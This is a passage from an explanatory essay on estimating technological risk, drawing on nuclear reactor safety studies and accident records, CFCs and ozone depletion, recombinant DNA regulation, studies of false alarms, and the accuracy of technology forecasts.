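Rasmussen's team reported medians, so understating the uncertainty can also lead to too low an estimate of the expected number of accidents. Under the log-normal distribution that the team assumed, a median of 1 in 20,000 with a 90% range of a factor of 5 either way gives a mean of about 1 in 12,400. With a factor of 25 either way, the mean is about 1 in 2,900.

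*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which draws on reviews for the American electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, which would make the study too pessimistic. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen himself agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

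In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said that it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. The summary, which was the most widely read part of the study, compared the chance of an accident at one of 100 reactors killing 1,000 people with the chance of a meteorite doing so, but didn't emphasize the uncertainty enough.

### Three Mile Island

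Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Emergency pumps started, but the operators mistakenly thought the system had too much water and reduced the flow, and about half the core melted.

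The study had covered much of this. It included interruptions to normal operation, valves that stuck open and small leaks, and identified such events and human error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Workers at Three Mile Island had also left valves closed on the backup water supply, a kind of maintenance error that the study's fault trees included.

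The study accounted less well for operators who turn down a safety system that is working. Its estimates of human error mostly covered people who forgot a step or failed to act in time. Lewis and colleagues had even counted human adaptability as a reason the study might overstate the risk. They had in mind a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when the staff kept a reactor cool with a pump intended for another purpose. At Three Mile Island, operators also intervened on their own judgement but made the accident worse.

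The study predicted the consequences for the public more accurately. It had concluded that a core could melt without killing anyone nearby, and the containment building at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radioactivity. The study estimated the most likely property damage from a melt at less than $1 million, but this excluded damage to the plant. The clean-up cost about $1 billion.

In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a similar reactor. The operators there also cut off emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. An analyst counting core melts would have recorded none for that year, although most of the failures that led to the later accident had already occurred at Davis-Besse.

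An analyst can include near misses in an accident rate by estimating how likely each was to become an accident. Rasmussen's team estimated that the Browns Ferry fire had about a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors by 1978. That one fire would add 1/300 ÷ 300, or 1 in 90,000 per reactor-year, which is more than a fifth of the total rate Rasmussen's team estimated for all causes.

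But the figure of 1 in 300 was doubtful. The team got it by assuming that the last four relief valves could have failed at any moment, and that their average lifetime was the five and a half hours they had lasted. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the valves had stopped working because they ran out of compressed air. By the team's reasoning, a car that travels 250 miles on a full tank would have about a one in seven chance of travelling 500 miles on the next tank.

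### The calculated rate and the worldwide record

At the study's rate, the chance of a core melt in those first 300 reactor-years was about 1.5%, or about 7% at the upper end of the study's range. Three Mile Island was therefore unlikely by the study's figures, but one accident could not prove them wrong.

Two more large accidents followed. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test for which operators had disabled safety systems. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to the melting of three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. These three accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years give a rate of

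3 / 20,000 = 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year

or three times the calculated rate. The comparison changes with what an analyst counts. The exposure figures here are rounded, and the last column treats events as independent:

| Events counted | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 accidents, all designs | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 | 8% |
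| 5 melted reactors, all designs | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 accidents, water-cooled designs like those in the study | 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.8 | 19% |
| 1 accident, United States | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |

The 0.4% figure is misleading because one tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns. It is fairer to count accidents, of which there were three. That gives a higher rate than the estimate of 1 in 20,000, but three accidents are too few to measure the rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000, so even half a century of operation has not ruled out the estimate.

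The record is strong evidence against the claim that the study was 12 times too pessimistic. If the true rate were 1 in 240,000, the chance of at least two accidents among the water-cooled reactors would be about 0.2%.

### Statistical studies of the accidents

Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimated the risk from the record alone. They counted four core-melt accidents in 14,816 reactor-years, or one per 3,704 reactor-years. Such counts depend partly on how much fuel has to melt for an accident to be included. The table above, for example, leaves out small partial melts at Saint-Laurent, a French plant, in 1969 and 1980.

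Rose and Sweeting's rate implies 1.2 accidents per decade for the roughly 440 reactors in operation. No accident occurred from 2016 to 2025, but at that rate the chance of a decade without one was 30%. Rose and Sweeting found little or no evidence, depending on which list of accidents they used, that the industry had become safer by learning from accidents.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) covers more events because it includes any that cost at least $20 million. It found that the rate of such events had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl, to about 0.003 per reactor-year. The industry may have learned to prevent moderate accidents without learning to prevent the largest. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. The costs follow a power law with an infinite average, so we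 can infer little about expected losses from the falling rate.

A common objection is that these studies pool very different designs. Chernobyl's reactor used graphite, could become unstable at low power and had no containment building like those around American reactors. These differences are a good reason to exclude it when estimating the risk of an American plant. But doing so removes a third of the accidents in the table, which makes the estimate for the remaining designs even less certain.

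Plants changed after each accident. Operators trained more on simulators after Three Mile Island, and many plants acquired portable pumps and generators after Fukushima. The old record therefore probably overstates the risk of a repeat of the same accident. However, the three accidents began in different ways, and fixing the cause of one did not prevent the next. An analyst who excluded every accident whose cause engineers had fixed would always estimate a rate near zero.

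### Common causes and missing sequences

At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators. Several generators give little protection if the same wave can reach them all. Adding up the risks of separate reactors does not show the chance that several will melt down at once, when the same staff and equipment have to deal with all of them. The same problem arises when adding up the risks of technologies that depend on one algorithm.

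The team had considered earthquakes and floods and judged that they contributed little to the risk. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed so little. One fire at Browns Ferry had already disabled several supposedly separate systems, yet the study did not identify fire as an important cause.

Rasmussen's team accepted that it could not prove its list complete, but thought it unlikely to have missed anything that would significantly change the total risk. The later experiments with a pruned fault tree give reason to doubt that judgment. Some of the Lewis group had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up, while others expected missing sequences to multiply the risk by a small factor at most.

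Analysts can effectively omit a cause from a risk estimate by leaving it off the tree or by giving it a probability near zero. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticises plant risk studies for assuming that ageing does no damage and that the steel vessel around the core cannot fail. Yet the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts had to close because its vessel might have become brittle. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of risk analysis harder to apply to AI because it assumes that analysts can specify most failures in advance, and language models work in much more open-ended settings than reactors.

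### Finding weak points with an unreliable total

The trees were still useful to engineers. Rasmussen's team found that the largest source of risk at one of the two plants it examined was a problem with check valves, which are supposed to let water flow in only one direction. By 1978, the reactors with this problem had dealt with it, which also made the study's total out of date by removing part of the risk the team had calculated.

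Lewis and colleagues recommended using the method much more widely to set priorities for research and inspection. They advised the NRC to rely on absolute probabilities only where it had adequate data, and to give only upper and lower bounds elsewhere. The NRC later replaced the 1975 estimates with a new study, which an outside committee began reviewing in 1989. Such calculations now play a major role in NRC regulation, alongside engineering judgement.

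A ranking of a reactor's weak points can be correct even when the estimate of total risk is far off. Suppose an analyst finds three ways for a core to melt, with rates of 30, 15 and 5 per million reactor-years, or one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years in total. If every rate is really ten times as high, repairing the first weak point still removes 60% of the risk. But if the analyst left out fires, which cause another 100 meltdowns per million reactor-years, the ranking omits the largest danger and the same repair removes only 20% of the risk.

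## Harms that technology assessments missed and harms they wrongly expected

Reactor analysts knew which event they feared, but with many technologies, nobody knows what harm to look for until millions of people depend on the product. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

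To deal with this problem, Collingridge recommended keeping several technologies available, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and choosing designs that still work tolerably when somebody makes a mistake. Genus and Stirling explain that he also thought experience with similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes before they knew much about a technology. This is the same idea as using a reference class.

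*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that later experience refutes the most pessimistic version of the dilemma. Some new technologies harm people in familiar ways. For instance, a new engine that burns a known fuel emits known gases, so regulators can predict much of its pollution before it goes on sale. The article finds control harder when a technology causes harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the technology is a broad, loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to fit all three descriptions.

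### Technology assessment

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects while there is still time to influence decisions about it. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to do this in 1972, and the office produced about 750 reports before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The reports usually described several policies and their probable consequences without recommending one, so they contain few numerical predictions that anyone could now check against what happened.

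According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, formal assessments were meant to guide decisions about risks in advance but have rarely done so. They have shifted to easier questions or become a formality. The article says this is largely because the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms come later and fall on everyone.

In the summer of 1974, when the office had barely opened, scientists published two warnings roughly a month apart, one about the gases in refrigerators and spray cans and the other about experiments with bacteria.

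### Chlorofluorocarbons

Refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, as a replacement. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic. Midgley demonstrated both properties in 1930 by inhaling the vapour and blowing out a candle with it. By the tests then in use, CFCs were much safer than the older refrigerants, and manufacturers later also used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioners.

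The tests dealt with the danger to someone standing next to a leak. They did not cover what happened to the gas afterwards. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the gases therefore drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light:

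Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the cycle, perhaps 100,000 times.

The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. It raised the estimate to about 16% in 1979 and lowered it to 2–4% in 1984. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and by 1984 regulating the remaining uses looked less urgent.

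In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone above their base had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had also recorded very low values, but the software that processed its data marked them as suspect.

The models included reactions between gases, but not reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. On these particles, two compounds that hold chlorine in a harmless form react with each other:

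HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms. The usual cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce there, but ClO can also react with itself in a cycle that does not need them. Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, and research flights in 1987 found the high levels of ClO that their explanation required. In September 1987, while scientists were still analysing the data from those flights, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production.

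#### What people could have foreseen

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear signal for action on CFCs to 1974, but accepts that people may have missed earlier clues, of which there were at least two. Laboratory chemists had shown by the 1930s that chlorine speeds up the breakdown of ozone in light. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported that a common CFC was present throughout the air he had sampled, in amounts close to the total that industry had released. He thought this could make CFCs useful for tracking winds, and saw no conceivable hazard in them.

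Midgley could hardly have predicted ozone loss in 1930, because chemists were only beginning to explain how the ozone layer forms. But someone could have asked where a gas that reacts with almost nothing ends up, and worked out that it accumulates. By the early 1970s, chemists understood how other gases destroy ozone in repeating cycles, so they could have anticipated the general danger perhaps a year or two before Molina and Rowland did. The Antarctic losses were much harder to foresee. An analyst in 1980 could have allowed for missing reactions, but had no reason to expect a third of the ozone to disappear in one place.

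The incident record did not help predict harm from CFCs. By 1974, people had used them for 44 years without a recorded injury from ozone loss. Applying the rule of three to those years gives an upper limit of about 0.07 harmful events a year, but nobody had been looking for this kind of harm.

Annual sales were also a poor measure of exposure. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, lasts about a century on average in the atmosphere, so roughly 60% of any release is still there after fifty years. The gas remains a danger after people stop using the product, as do encrypted messages that attackers have copied and stored. This is an extreme form of Collingridge's problem, because even an immediate ban would have removed very little of the gas already in the air.

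### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and colleagues feared that modified bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off adding certain genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria, and to put off inserting DNA from animal viruses.

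The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched its estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of this research, turned the agreement into rules in 1976. The rules defined four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. For some experiments, they also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

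The institutes began relaxing the rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. Nobody has traced an epidemic to the experiments that worried Berg and his colleagues.

The absence of recorded harm under strict rules could mean that the fear was mistaken or that precaution worked. When researchers gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, the bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself, which suggests that the fear was mistaken. But the rules were strictest when people knew least, so precaution may also have prevented harm.

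The relaxation of the rules helps to show whether the experiments were harmless or containment prevented accidents. Suppose that in 1976 a biologist thinks an experiment is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, where a dangerous experiment would cause an accident in 10% of years under ordinary conditions and 1% of years under strict containment. After three years without an accident under strict containment, the chance that the experiment is dangerous is still 49%. After twenty more years without an accident under ordinary conditions, it falls to about 11%. So for the many experiments that regulators exempted, the later record is good evidence that the original estimate of the risk was too high. It is much weaker evidence about experiments that still require strict containment.

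The decision may have been right even if the prediction was wrong, because a seven-month delay was minor compared with the epidemic that the scientists thought possible, and the rules included a way to loosen them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have managed risks from research itself better than many other risks. In 1975 only a limited number of laboratories could do this work, while CFCs were already in kitchens around the world.

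The meeting also had a narrow agenda, which left out biological weapons. The Soviet Union later used genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme. It is fair to say that the feared laboratory accidents did not happen, but that does not cover every use of the technology.

### Counting false alarms

Two famous cases can't show how often warnings are wrong. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tried to find out in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007) by collecting cases that somebody had already called a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner present the results in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume covered only harms on which governments acted too late. Its editors had invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution, but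 received no suitable ones.

The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, which gave them 88 cases. They counted a case as a false alarm if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
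|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Other risks from the same source | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in preserved meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

The other three false alarms led to the slow approval of food irradiation in the United States, the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, and extra planting of maize in 1971 against a crop disease. Two of the four, swine flu and the crop disease, were natural threats rather than dangers of a technology.

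Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed harms, but their sample can't support that. Most of the 88 cases came from four works, and all were cases that somebody had chosen to criticise. The sample leaves out needless rules that nobody publicised and necessary rules that nobody disputed. At best, it shows how often such criticism was justified. Finding the rate of false alarms among regulations would require a random sample of regulations.

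Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects to the criteria instead, arguing that the reviewers classed many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately high upper limits as true values. This again confuses an upper limit with a best guess, and it could hide false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

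The reviewers classed 64 cases as real, unsettled or false. If regulators acted on all 64, the share of false alarms would be between 6%, if every unsettled risk proves real, and 56%, if none does.

A different list gives a much higher rate of false alarms. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who examined 31 public controversies over technology and health between 1948 and 1971. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had chosen the cases in the 1970s, so Mazur could not select them by outcome. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. If the 31 cases were a random sample, the 95% interval for the mistaken share would be about 26% to 59%.

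Mazur counted mistaken warnings even when regulators did not act on them, which is one reason his figure is higher. He also found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. Heavy news coverage made no difference to whether a warning was right. Molina and Rowland's correct warning and Berg's mistaken one both came from research at recognised institutions.

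Both lists include only technologies that someone had warned about, so they can't be used to estimate how many harms came without warning. CFCs, for example, would not have been on either list before 1974. The share of warnings that prove false also depends on how rare real harm is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new technologies cause serious harm, and assessors warn about 15 of those and about 3% of the harmless ones. About two thirds of their warnings will be false, even though they correctly cleared about 97% of the harmless technologies.

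#### A false alarm can be a reasonable decision

In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford asked for $135 million to make vaccine for the whole country. According to Hansen and Tickner, the 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, the money was worth spending if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%.

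The expected pandemic never came, and the vaccine itself did harm. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. That rate implies 200 to 400 cases among the 40 million people vaccinated. A member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, much as Collingridge would have advised. Other officials thought that distributing it would take too long once the virus was spreading.

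### Forecasts of arrival dates

A technology can turn out to be harmless or fail to arrive at all. Researchers have measured the accuracy of forecasts about technologies' arrival more systematically than the accuracy of warnings about their harms. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared nine features of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate overall and the best at predicting when something would happen. Expert judgement produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, whether or not the predicted timing was right.

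The researchers counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the predicted waiting time, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years and a twenty-year forecast by up to six. Despite this wider margin, only 14% of forecasts beyond ten years succeeded, compared with about 38 to 39% of forecasts at horizons of up to ten years.

Fye and colleagues also found that events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later. These errors don't cancel out in the term for future technologies. Suppose an analyst estimating risk over the next ten years expects a technology to arrive in twelve. The analyst would enter zero years of use. But if the technology is equally likely to arrive after eight years or sixteen, the average is one year of use within the decade.

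The accuracy of technology forecasts differs by subject. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they called very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed the list. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct.

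Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a more favourable overall result. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to score 81 forecasts for 2020 from 1990s publications, including a novel. Accuracy was high by several measures, but the scoring was generous in some ways. Scorers could give partial credit, and a forecast counted as fully correct if any country had a tested system, even if no army used it widely. Kott and Perconti also turned statements such as "this may be possible if research succeeds" into plain predictions, which made the scoring stricter.

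Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doubts that anyone can learn much from studies of old long-range forecasts. The forecasts are often too vague to score. One from 1964 promised "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Most forecasters did not state how confident they were, and researchers rarely had a simple rule to compare the forecasts with. Without that comparison, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Kott and Perconti describe a study of mental health care that is easier to interpret. In 1981 forecasters said that nine developments would happen by 2011 and nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, a score that someone tossing coins would match or beat about 5% of the time.

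These studies mostly measure whether and when a technology appears. They provide evidence about the probability of arrival in the formula for the future term, but almost none about the added rate of harm or its severity. Kott and Perconti excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where an error about harm would matter most. A list of predicted inventions also can't show how many important inventions the forecasters failed to predict.

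One exception is a 1972 forecast, quoted by Muehlhauser, that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370. This was a good forecast of a quantity that causes harm, but it was based on a physical trend that people were already measuring, and nobody was measuring a comparable trend for CFCs in 1960.

### Two kinds of error in one estimate

Forecasts can err in both directions even within one field. Cryptographers first greatly underestimated progress in factoring and later allowed for too much. An analyst can't count on missed harms and false alarms to cancel out, because they affect different parts of the future term. A false alarm makes the entry for a listed technology too high, while a missed harm leaves the residual category too low.

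Suppose an analyst lists ten technologies and expects each to cause 0.02 serious accidents over the next decade, for a total of 0.20. If 40% of such fears prove unfounded and the analyst has not already allowed for this, the total should be 0.12. If similar past lists included the causes of only half the eventual accidents, the analyst should add another 0.12 for unlisted causes. The corrected total is 0.24, close to the original, but half of it comes from unlisted causes, which spending on the ten listed technologies would not reduce.

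The two percentages in this example can't be estimated from famous cases. People remember CFCs because the harm was global, and biologists remember Asilomar partly because they organised it themselves. A technology that worried nobody and harmed nobody gives people nothing to remember. Someone who studies only disasters will conclude that the residual category should be very large, while someone who studies only scares will want to cut every entry on the list.

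A fairer test would select technologies without regard to what happened later, for example by drawing at random from the products that went on sale in 1960. Researchers would then compare what assessors said at the time with the harm that followed. None of the studies above did this. Even a sample of several hundred products might include only a few that caused serious harm, so the result would be imprecise, and a result based on products from 1960 might not apply to future technologies.
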